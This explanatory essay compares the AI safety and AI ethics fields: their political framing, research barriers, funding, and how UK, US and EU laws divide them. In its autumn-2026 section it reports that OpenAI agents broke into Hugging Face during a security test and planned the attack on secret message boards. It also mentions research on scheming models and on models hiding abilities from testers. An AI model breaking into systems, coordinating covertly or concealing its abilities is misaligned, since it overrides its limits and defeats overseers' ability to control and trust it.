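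A broad definition of "safety" might make the term a partisan target as well as dilute it. Google's Gemini had recently angered many conservatives by producing pictures of America's founding fathers as Black. Someone who attended a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee worried that if "safety" covered both content moderation and bioweapons, conservatives would dismiss all of it as "woke AI". Albergotti shares the concern and asks readers to imagine that the US agency protecting workers from injury also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions.

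His comparison is a good argument against giving one agency every job, but separate agencies can handle problems that share a name. "Public health" covers both vaccines and sewers, for example, without anyone expecting the same people to run them. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, also disputed the history, telling Albergotti that early work on safe algorithms had always used a broad definition and that the British government was the one changing it. She thought that protecting teenagers' mental health and shielding older people from fraud had support in both parties.

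Later events support part of each view. The British and American governments have since narrowed the mandates of their AI safety institutes towards security, so the broad definition did prove politically fragile. But a narrow focus on extinction has not kept safety out of politics. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* reports that in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, the US Defense Department demanded "Americanism, not effective altruism" in a post. The same month Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, joined the socialist senator Bernie Sanders to call for restrictions on AI. Bannon's concerns include lost jobs, child safety and the power of technology companies, so some present harms evidently attract broader support than bias does.

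In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the commentator Anton Leicht raises a newer version of the worry. He fears that safety will become an "omnicause" that takes up everyone's complaints, and that the laws that pass will then leave out extinction risk. He thinks child safety bills and bans on new data centres may be popular without being good policy. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will listen to whichever groups organise, and that safety researchers who stay out of politics will get nothing. A 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, partly supports McCoy. Extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. People who want laws to address it may therefore need allies, though nobody has shown that such a coalition would keep extinction risk in the laws that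 pass.

### Can everyday harms add up to a catastrophe?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose study with Gyevnár measured how rarely the fields discuss each other, proposes a way to remove part of the conflict. In the familiar scenario, which she calls "decisive", a very powerful system escapes control and causes a disaster in one overt event. In her "accumulative" scenario, AI causes many smaller kinds of harm, which interact and gradually weaken economic and political institutions. Eventually a shock that society would once have survived causes a collapse it can't reverse.

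A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a society suffers one serious shock every ten years, and each shock has a 1% chance of causing permanent collapse. The risk over a century is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 10%. Now suppose disinformation, insecure software and mass unemployment weaken the society until each shock has a 5% chance. The risk over a century becomes 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%, although none of those harms was a catastrophe in itself. The hard part would be finding out whether real harms have anything like this effect.

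*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related argument that existing kinds of AI could increase existential risks from other sources, though AI could also help reduce them. One respondent quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) thought the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI rather than from slow structural harms. If this is right, someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe still has a strong reason to work on disinformation or the concentration of power.

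One objection is that the collapse of a society may not count as "existential", since people can survive it and Swoboda and colleagues propose keeping the word for human extinction. Other philosophers also apply it to permanent collapse or an inescapable dystopia, so the disagreement is partly about terms. A more serious difficulty is that damage doesn't always accumulate. A scandal over faulty software can lead to better laws, and societies have recovered from wars and depressions. To show that AI is different, someone would have to identify which harms reinforce each other and explain why the usual repairs would fail.

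The argument also helps only some of the people who study present harms. A face classifier that fails on darker-skinned women treats them unfairly, but it is unlikely to cause a civilisation to collapse. Ethics researchers could reasonably refuse to rank injustices by how much they contribute to a collapse. The accumulative scenario also doesn't make the decisive one less likely. Swoboda and colleagues make a similar point about the view that we could prevent an AI catastrophe by dealing with ordinary human failings such as recklessness. They say those failings are worth tackling anyway, but this doesn't show that research on superintelligence is unnecessary, especially if humanity gets only one chance.

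### The dispute of autumn 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, during an internal security test. Other companies then disclosed similar incidents. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among those who then called for a slowdown. By then 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, according to the data scientist David Shor, whose finding is cited in The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*. Hoes and Gilardi's participants had answered two years earlier, when such warnings had much less support.

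The distraction claim soon returned. *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* argues that fear of disobedient AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that does exactly what its owners want. Its main example is Lavender, a tool that, according to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, drew up lists of people for Israel's army to kill in Gaza. The army often attacked them at home at night, when their families were there. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech’s Current Harms* argues that the real threat is the spread of non-autonomous systems. In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Grossman (2026) says AI's problems are multiplying but sees no "digital demon" among them.

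*Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, another essay in The Nation, treats the break-ins as a reason to fear a catastrophe and regulate aggressively. It cites an independent investigation that found the agents had planned the attack on secret message boards. These incidents make the old contrast between real and hypothetical harm harder to maintain. In 2023 critics could describe loss of control as speculation, but Hugging Face was a real victim. Human extinction is still a prediction, though, and people can disagree about how strongly a break-in supports it.

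The strongest new evidence for distraction concerns legislation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes a draft that the company has been promoting in Washington. Under the draft, outside evaluators would inspect AI companies, and a federal judge could halt a model's release. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Politico report on when a judge could do so. There would have to be a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

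A model that discriminated against thousands of job applicants would not qualify. The draft would also prevent any federal agency other than the Commerce Department from ordering a company to stop releasing a model. So besides leaving everyday harms for later, it would take one possible remedy for them away from other regulators. Merchant, a technology journalist, calls the bill "a bad joke". But it is still a draft, and Truthout complains that public panic about AI has led to little legislation because lawmakers feared that regulation would hold back innovation at home and let China gain ground. If so, fear of catastrophe has not yet produced many laws that could crowd out others.

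Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, thinks the greater danger is that companies will use apocalyptic warnings to avoid regulation. In *Slippery slop*, she accuses Amodei of proposing that AI companies police themselves. Anthropic's bill doesn't quite fit that description, because it provides for outside inspection and a court order. But her alternative would serve both agendas. She wants officials to use existing law on defective products, negligence and consumer protection, and to hold executives responsible under state and federal law for the attack on Hugging Face.

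A legal scholar makes a similar proposal in Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, which discusses the Hugging Face attack alongside the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had heavily used a Character.AI chatbot. The scholar would base companies' duties on the interests that AI can threaten, such as privacy, autonomy, equality and safety. A regulator could then take up either case without first deciding whether it belonged to safety or ethics, although a regulator with a small staff would still have to choose which to investigate first.

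## What stops researchers from combining the fields?

Most researchers who could combine safety with ethics run into practical obstacles first, and don't seem to reject the other field's aims. Studies of people are slow and expensive, students depend on supervisors who may not want such studies, and researchers in the two fields disagree about what counts as good evidence. Safety researchers also have their own funders, forums and training programmes, which they built when most academics took little interest in their subject.

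### What researchers value and what they do

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 about human research, their term for collecting data directly from people, for example through interviews, experiments or fieldwork. This overlaps with combining the fields but isn't the same thing. Ethics researchers have long used interviews and participatory methods, while safety researchers mostly test models. A safety researcher who wants to know how a model affects its users therefore often needs skills that are more common in ethics.

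Respondents said how often they did several kinds of research with people and how interested they were in including each kind in their work. In every discipline, they were on average more interested in each kind than their current practice reflected. They were more interested in studies in real settings than in laboratory studies, but showed no clear preference for statistics over interviews.

This gap is hard to interpret. One scale ran from "never" to "always" and the other from "definitely not" to "definitely", so the difference between them doesn't measure how much research is missing. Someone who would definitely use interviews may be right to use them only occasionally. Bo and colleagues also did not ask the same questions about benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to score models, and busy people might want to do more of those too.

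The survey also asked how useful various methods would be for dealing with four risks. For each risk, Bo and colleagues compared the ratings of methods that study people with the ratings of methods that don't. They modelled the difference using the seriousness of the risk, whether it already exists, and the respondent's discipline. Adding up their estimates gives roughly these preferences for studying people, in points on a five-point scale:

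| Risk | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring | +0.74 | +0.42 |
| Human extinction | +0.41 | +0.09 |
| Programmers losing their skills | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| Languages dying out | +0.03 | −0.29 |

Technical researchers still preferred human research for biased decisions, and they rated the two approaches about equally for extinction and lost skills. Bo and colleagues say that technical researchers "undervalue" human research, but the ratings can't show which group is right. Each risk also had its own list of methods. One option for extinction was to interview teams that had deployed powerful AI, and a respondent could doubt that this would help without doubting human research in general.

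Researchers from different disciplines did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the risks were. One interviewee said that the safety and ethics communities had similar goals but different methods. Yet technical researchers reported collaborating with other disciplines less than sociotechnical and governance researchers did. This fits the co-authorship pattern Roytburg and Miller found.

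All of these findings come from an unusual sample. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from attendees of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a professional body for both fields. They chose this conference because it attracts many more technical safety researchers than the main ethics conferences. But people who dislike working with the other field had little reason to attend, and most of those who agreed to an interview were probably already interested in human research. Over 90% of respondents worked in North America or Europe, and only seven worked in industry.

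Bo and colleagues argue that the real effects are probably stronger than the ones they measured, because they reached too few sceptics. This is plausible for the difference between technical and sociotechnical researchers, but less so for the gap between interest and practice, because including more sceptics would have lowered the average interest and narrowed that gap.

### Time, money and supervisors

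Respondents also rated how much various barriers had affected their ability to do human research, from 0 for no impact to 4 for a high impact. Lack of time came top, with an average of 2.6. The table gives some of the others:

| Barrier | All respondents | Technical | Sociotechnical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
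| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Getting ethics approval | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Worries about career | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Shortages of money and participants affected both groups about equally. The significant differences between disciplines were in uncertainty about methods, preference for existing data, and ethics approval. Technical researchers could get help with methods and ethics approval fairly easily by working with someone who has done such studies before. Lack of time is harder to judge, because researchers who say they don't have time may also mean that they would rather do something else.

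Estimates from two interviewees show how large the difference in cost can be. One, a technical researcher, had planned a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI, at an estimated cost of $300,000, but had to abandon it after losing a major grant. The other put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. For the price of the neuroscience study, a funder could pay for 300 such papers. These two estimates are at opposite extremes, though, because neuroscience is unusually expensive and the figure for the computational paper almost certainly excludes salaries.

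Human studies can also go wrong in ways that benchmarks don't. One interviewee had to recruit participants several times because scammers pretended to have the rare qualifications the study required. Others struggled to reach doctors and patients. Fieldwork depends on good relationships with partner organisations, and a governance researcher said it might take ten times as long to produce a smaller study. An experienced researcher who runs large human studies reportedly wanted to go back to benchmarks because they produce a finished result after a few months' work.

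Supervisors add to the pressure on students. One interviewee's mentors opposed any work with human subjects. Another described an adviser who wanted only better benchmark scores and progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. The student planned to "shoehorn in" the important questions while making the work look like an ordinary AI doctorate. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research.

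Career worries nevertheless scored lowest of the twelve barriers in the survey by Bo and colleagues. Most respondents may not have been much affected by them, or people whose careers suffered may have left the field before the survey.

### The danger of "human-washing"

Requiring researchers to study people would not necessarily produce better evidence. Bo and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for including human subjects superficially, so that a study appears valid when it isn't. They worry that conferences will come to treat participants as a checklist item.

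In an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, friendlier chatbots lost most of their early appeal within four weeks. So a company that tested its chatbot on 2,000 people for one afternoon could truthfully say it had studied real users and still draw the wrong conclusion about long-term use.

Some interviewees thought existing studies already had such faults. One called the randomised trials of how people work with AI badly designed and poorly controlled. Many technical researchers favour "uplift" studies, trials that measure how much AI improves people's performance at a task. Bo and colleagues value these but point out that the tasks are often unrealistic, and that an average improvement doesn't explain how people used the AI or how harm would come about.

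The opposite mistake is to leave people out and assume how they will react. Researchers in explainable AI built tools that give reasons for a model's decisions, assuming these would help people work with the model. Later experiments found that explanations could make people rely on the model too much and make worse decisions. Safety researchers who design a safeguard without testing it with its users could make the same mistake.

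### Different evidence, different objects, different words

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot makes people dependent on it. Interviews with ten heavy users might reveal why it happens, perhaps because the chatbot answers at three in the morning when friends are asleep, but could not show how common it is. A trial with thousands of people could measure the average effect but might not explain it. A benchmark could count how often the chatbot encourages people to see their friends but would not show whether they do.

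These methods complement each other, but researchers often learn to trust only one kind. A technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. A sociotechnical researcher blamed the field's "obsession with scaling" for the belief that researchers can't learn much from ten people. Technical researchers also criticised their own side. One complained that people invent a scale from 0 to 100 and then treat it as a measure of goodness.

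Catastrophes present a different difficulty because they haven't happened, so there are no victims to interview. Safety researchers have to rely on forecasts, theory and experiments that provoke bad behaviour in a model. Someone used to documented harm may reasonably find this evidence too speculative, while someone worried about extinction may reasonably think it reckless to wait for anything better. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes a team of researchers who take the risk of scheming AI seriously but compare research on it to ape language studies from 50 years ago, in which hopeful scientists read too much into what they saw. The team wants the research to continue with stricter experiments.

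The fields also study different things. Roytburg and Miller say that safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, whereas ethics researchers trace it to a social system that repeats past injustice. If a firm trained a hiring tool on its past hiring decisions and the tool rejected most women, a safety researcher might correct the objective. An ethics researcher might ask why the firm had hired so few women and whether it should automate hiring at all.

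Engineers sometimes reply that they can't do much with such questions because a demand for justice or inclusion may be too vague to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the "Scoping Argument". It is a fair complaint if the engineer has to decide what code to write, but it doesn't apply to the firm, which could scrap the tool or change how managers use it.

Differences in vocabulary also cause confusion. Ethics researchers usually file work on opaque models under "transparency", while safety researchers usually use "interpretability", so a search for one term can miss useful work under the other.

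Researchers can also use the same words for different activities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's choices to train a model but doesn't study the people, whereas a trial of emotional dependence does. Researchers doing either could say their work "involves humans", and a reader who took them to mean the same thing would think safety researchers know much more about users than they do.

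### A community with its own institutions

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes the safety community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The researchers studied four activities that hold it together: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. In their account, a student might join a university club, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, discuss it online, and choose a career in a technology company based on those discussions. Later the student would find the same community influencing journalists and governments.

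Ahmed and colleagues see effective altruism and concern for the distant future as foundations of the AI safety community. Someone who shares those beliefs can get training, money, colleagues and readers without meeting anyone from AI ethics. But the study deliberately excludes other communities, so it can't show that safety researchers are more insular than ethics researchers. Ethics researchers also have their own conferences and shared assumptions.

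Safety researchers built these institutions partly because nobody else would. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, compared with over a thousand by 2025. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice within the movement, credits much of this growth to deliberate recruitment and training. If the risk was urgent and neglected, waiting for universities to study it would have been a serious mistake.

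The other defence is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Researchers can post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum and get detailed replies at once. An independent researcher who had been hiring for a new team said it was easier to choose people he already knew, because he had to vet strangers.

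Hiring acquaintances is less efficient if it leads a group to repeat others' work. Specialists in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and rediscover existing methods. The field's forums can also make it hard for outsiders to take part. Joining the Alignment Forum requires "significant trust" from existing members, and a professional job in alignment isn't enough. The argument that AI safety is neglected has weakened too. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and university students now want to study the subject.

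Some critics have a deeper objection, which makes them reluctant to cooperate at all. Silva and Oduro cite Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who argue that AI safety descends from a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres added that some proponents of these ideologies count our "post-human" successors as part of humanity, so by their definition our species could disappear without humanity going extinct.

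This history is relevant because a person's philosophy may affect which problems they choose and whom they consult, but it can't show that a particular result is wrong. For example, a test that detects when a model is lying works equally well whatever its inventor thinks about post-humans. Torres also accepts that many people at AI companies reject these ideas or don't know about them.

Critics of AI have had trouble getting published as well. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf edited the special issue of *First Monday* that included Ahmed and colleagues' study. They told Hendrix that reviewers elsewhere had discouraged some contributors from writing about power or seeming negative about the computing community. So they had contributors review each other's papers, in a process they called supportive. This got the papers into print, but critics of safety research would surely object if safety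 researchers did the same.

### Who pays for the research

Private donors provide much of the funding for AI safety. The largest known source is probably Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism. Transformer, a publication that Coefficient Giving also funds, reported that the donor had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI", including universities and individual researchers. Transformer also reported that US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research.

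*Math for AI safety* (2026) also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute as funders, so some of the money now comes from government. These sums are hard to compare with spending on ethics, because university staff do much of the ethics research and their salaries don't appear in any list of AI grants.

Relying on a few donors is risky. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, made large grants in 2022 and closed when his exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed told Hendrix that some of its money had paid for computer science professors to take time off from teaching. The professors thought of it as an ordinary grant and did not ask what the donor wanted to promote. Ahmed had also seen people on forums advise each other not to mention links to effective altruism.

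The same few organisations also supply many of the field's staff. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, began as a project of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it hired people who had worked for Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled these relationships in good faith. But a researcher might hesitate to criticise an organisation that could be their next employer or funder, and disclosing a grant would not remove that worry.

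### Inside companies

Companies could bring the fields together more easily than universities, since they employ both kinds of researcher and can observe millions of users. How much influence those researchers have depends partly on where in the company they work. Some work in a policy office that writes rules, and others in a product team that helps engineers apply them. Microsoft had both until early 2023, when it laid off its product team, called Ethics and Society, and kept its policy office, the Office of Responsible AI.

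Companies cut or disbanded several other teams around then. Twitter dismissed most of its algorithmic ethics team in November 2022, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team a year later. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligent AI, less than a year after creating it. These cuts affected research on both fairness and catastrophic risk, so neither field could rely on companies to keep its teams.

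The largest developers now seem to handle catastrophic risks more formally than harms such as unfair treatment. Silva and Oduro say that concern about catastrophic risks has shaped the safety frameworks these companies publish, and that the frameworks are designed internally, without consulting communities. An employee who finds that a model could help build a weapon may be able to point to a written threshold, while one who finds that it treats some users unfairly may have to persuade a product manager to act.

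Companies also influence which findings reach the public. An anonymous former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this discouraged people from starting some projects. This is only one account, but such commercial pressure would affect safety and ethics researchers alike. Bo and colleagues say that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had until very recently focused more on what models can do than on how people use them, but they cite newer company research on users' emotional well-being and on how people learn skills.

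Outside universities, researchers often have no formal ethics board to approve a study of people. A manager at one non-profit addresses this by funding student fellowships at universities, which can provide ethical oversight and are less likely to have a commercial interest in the result. Companies could make similar arrangements and give academics access to data on real-world use, as OpenAI did in its trial of ChatGPT with MIT.

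### Attempts to bring researchers together

IASEAI is the most direct attempt so far to bring the two fields together. Interviewees told Bo and colleagues that they liked the idea of its conference but that safety still dominated. One said this was because "the safety groups have money and presence". Another thought the attempts to connect people were superficial and "didn't quite work this year". The study included only 17 interviews, too few to establish what most people at the conference thought.

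Inviting both groups to a conference may achieve little if they attend different sessions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that parallel tracks can let each community state its priorities while avoiding hard questions. They suggest debates, workshops designed for disagreement, and teams from both fields attacking the same model. They also distinguish working on a shared problem from merging communities or worldviews, which may be neither possible nor desirable. For example, two researchers can design a better chatbot test together even if they disagree about the far future.

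Using reviewers from different fields could help papers that fall between those fields, but the effect depends on how the reviewers' decisions are combined. Suppose a computer scientist and a sociologist would each independently accept 40% of such papers. If both have to approve, only 16% will get in. If one approval is enough, 64% will, including some that the other reviewer would have rejected for good reasons. Editors could instead ask each reviewer to judge only the parts they are qualified to assess.

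*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct under which safety researchers would share their materials publicly, document their work and let others verify it. This would help outsiders check claims that now depend heavily on trust and reputation, but it would not give them a reason to read the work. Companies may also refuse to publish details that could help competitors or attackers.

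Bo and colleagues propose changes that deal more directly with the barriers in their survey. They want universities to let students have supervisors from two disciplines, and existing safety fellowships to add places for human research. They also ask funders to allow for the higher costs of this research and to word their calls so that people outside technical fields apply. Past programmes, such as OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, focused mainly on technical work. One interviewee who reviews grant applications has seen funders begin to include sociotechnical research.

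## How do laws and public bodies divide safety from ethics?

Governments divide safety from ethics when they decide what an agency will test, which risks a company must assess and who can complain. They tend to give catastrophic risks to technical bodies that deal with a few large developers, and discrimination to regulators that deal with the employers, banks and police forces using AI. Britain and the United States sharpened this division in 2025, and the drafters of a European code argued over it for months. In September 2026 a committee of the British Parliament proposed covering both kinds of harm in one law.

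### Two institutes change their names

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to eWeek, the institute was to explore all of AI's risks, including social harms. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) describes its aims as tackling security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, and the possible loss of control over a superintelligence. The American institute had an even wider remit, which Albergotti said ran from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

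On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out plans for a criminal misuse team at the institute, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

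Kyle (2025) explained the decision ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, and that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. His department was dealing with bias in other ways, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance (methods for checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly).

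It is unclear how much bias research the institute gave up. Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work wouldn't change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the new name mainly described what the staff were already doing. But the announcement ended any expectation that the institute would test advanced models for bias, and Kyle did not say who would do so instead. His department no longer exists, as Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* notes, so another part of government would now have to take on its fairness work.

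The American change came on 3 June 2025, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The table compares the center with the British institute, using Kyle's announcement and letter and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the government emphasised | Studying criminal misuse; testing models from any country, open or closed | Acting as industry's main contact in government; checking rival countries' AI for hidden flaws; resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation |
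| Security risks it named | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons |
| Bias | Excluded by name | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Included | Not mentioned |
| Main reason | Protecting the public from the most serious risks, which would also help AI spread through the economy | Freeing innovators from "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security |

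Critics tend to call both changes a retreat from ethics, but the American one may also have been a retreat from safety research. Lutnick's centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", a phrase officials could use to set aside loss of control over AI until someone had demonstrated it. Kyle, by contrast, warned Onwurah that the models themselves, not only malicious users, could be dangerous.

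Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, sees the renaming as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, sees the same core mission under a new name. Both are partly right, because the centre still tests models for dangerous abilities but also has to promote the industry it tests. In Britain, AI Now raised a different concern, arguing that the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory marked a turn towards military and security uses of AI.

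### How discrimination moved through the European code

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both safety and ethical risks. Under the act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are specific to the models' most advanced capabilities and could spread widely and damage public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The act's introductory text lists harmful bias and discrimination as one example.

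A code of practice sets out how companies can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies. Around 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups, commented in four working groups during the drafting, while independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. One chair was Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who also leads the International AI Safety Report.

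The place of fundamental rights changed as the drafts went on:

| Version | What companies had to do about discrimination |
|---|---|
| First and second drafts, November and December 2024 | Assess large-scale discrimination as one of the listed systemic risks |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Nothing compulsory; discrimination moved to a list of additional risks that companies could consider |
| Final code, July 2025 | Consider whether the model poses risks to fundamental rights, and assess any that qualify as systemic |

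In the final code, four risks always count as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

The third draft angered several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act. They told the Commission that a code could not make the act's compulsory requirements optional. The Center for Democracy and Technology's European office objected on similar grounds. Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the drafting, complaining that the text neglected threats to reliable information and that industry had too much influence.

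The third draft required companies to consider whether a more capable model would make cyberattacks worse or more widespread, but did not require them to consider this for discrimination. The act's definition of systemic risk offers a reasonable argument for the difference. A systemic risk must be specific to a model's most advanced capabilities, and a simple scoring formula can discriminate against job applicants as badly as an advanced model can. Discrimination by ordinary software is a serious problem, but this part of the act may not have been meant to solve it. However, criminals also carried out cyberattacks long before they had advanced AI, so the relevant question for both harms is what a more capable model adds.

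The final code restores some of the balance. Suppose a model tends to rate CVs lower when they carry names common in one ethnic group. Its developer must now consider discrimination when it lists possible risks. If the developer concludes that the problem isn't specific to advanced capabilities, it can stop there. It can't stop there with cyberattacks, however unlikely it thinks they are. The recruiter using the model may still have duties under the act's separate rules for high-risk uses, some of which involve assessing effects on people's rights.

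Some companies also objected to the code. Meta refused to sign it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models. A business that builds products on such a model can complain to the office about the developer. A rejected job applicant can complain to a national authority, but would first need to suspect that AI was involved in the rejection.

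### A report on risks and a recommendation on ethics

Two international documents divide the subject in much the same way. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries nominated advisers. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021 with the support of all 193 member states at the time.

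| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UNESCO's Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | General-purpose AI | AI of every kind |
| Purpose | Summarises evidence and avoids recommending policies | Tells governments what they should do, without binding them |
| Main subjects | Misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society | Eleven policy areas, including data, gender, the environment, culture, work and health |
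| Treatment of discrimination | No section of its own | A principle of fairness and non-discrimination, and measures throughout |
| Treatment of loss of control | A section of its own | General principles on safety and human oversight |

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, had a section on bias and others on privacy, copyright and the environment. Critics sometimes say that the report neglects bias, but this is not true of that edition. A witness cited it in evidence published by UK Parliament, saying that ministers had no plan for the broad range of current risks it described.

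The criticism fits the 2026 edition much better. That edition concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable systems, in eight sections. Four cover misuse: criminal use of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Two cover malfunctions: unreliable systems and loss of control. The last two cover jobs and human autonomy. Ethics researchers study several of these subjects, so the report doesn't ignore social harm, but bias no longer gets the separate treatment it had a year earlier. This was a choice about scope, and the report does not claim that bias has become less important.

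UNESCO's Recommendation has the opposite gap. It includes safety and security among its principles and says that people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI, but it gives governments almost no help with a model that hides its abilities from testers. This is understandable, since UNESCO finished the text a year before ChatGPT appeared. Still, a government that relied on either document alone would miss much of what the other covers.

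### Two kinds of American state law

American states have written separate laws for developers of the most advanced models and for organisations that use automated systems to make decisions about people. California has both:

| Law | Who must act | What they must do | Since or from | Who can complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of the most computationally demanding models, with the heaviest duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days | January 2026 | Employees have protection if they report dangers; anyone can report an incident to the state's emergency office |
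| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Publish a safety plan and report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | Only the attorney general can sue |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Businesses above certain size or data thresholds that use automated systems for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing | Tell people beforehand, explain decisions on request and, in many cases, let people opt out | January 2027 for existing uses | Any consumer, including a worker or applicant, to the state privacy agency |
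| Illinois's 2024 amendment to its Human Rights Act | Employers that use AI in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal | Tell workers about it and avoid discriminatory effects | January 2026 | Workers and applicants, to the state human rights department |

The first kind of law leaves out most discrimination because of how it defines a catastrophe. California's law defines one as a single incident in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of a few specified ways, such as by helping to make a weapon. Discrimination against job applicants would not count under this law or the draft federal bill that Anthropic has promoted, however many people it affected.

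The laws on decisions have gaps too. An employer in Illinois is responsible for discriminatory effects but may know little about how the developer trained the model. California's rules on automated decisions apply only when technology fully or substantially replaces a human decision. A business can avoid them if a manager who understands the system's output reviews it and makes the final choice. This exemption makes sense if the manager thinks about each case, but much less sense if the manager has too many applications to do so.

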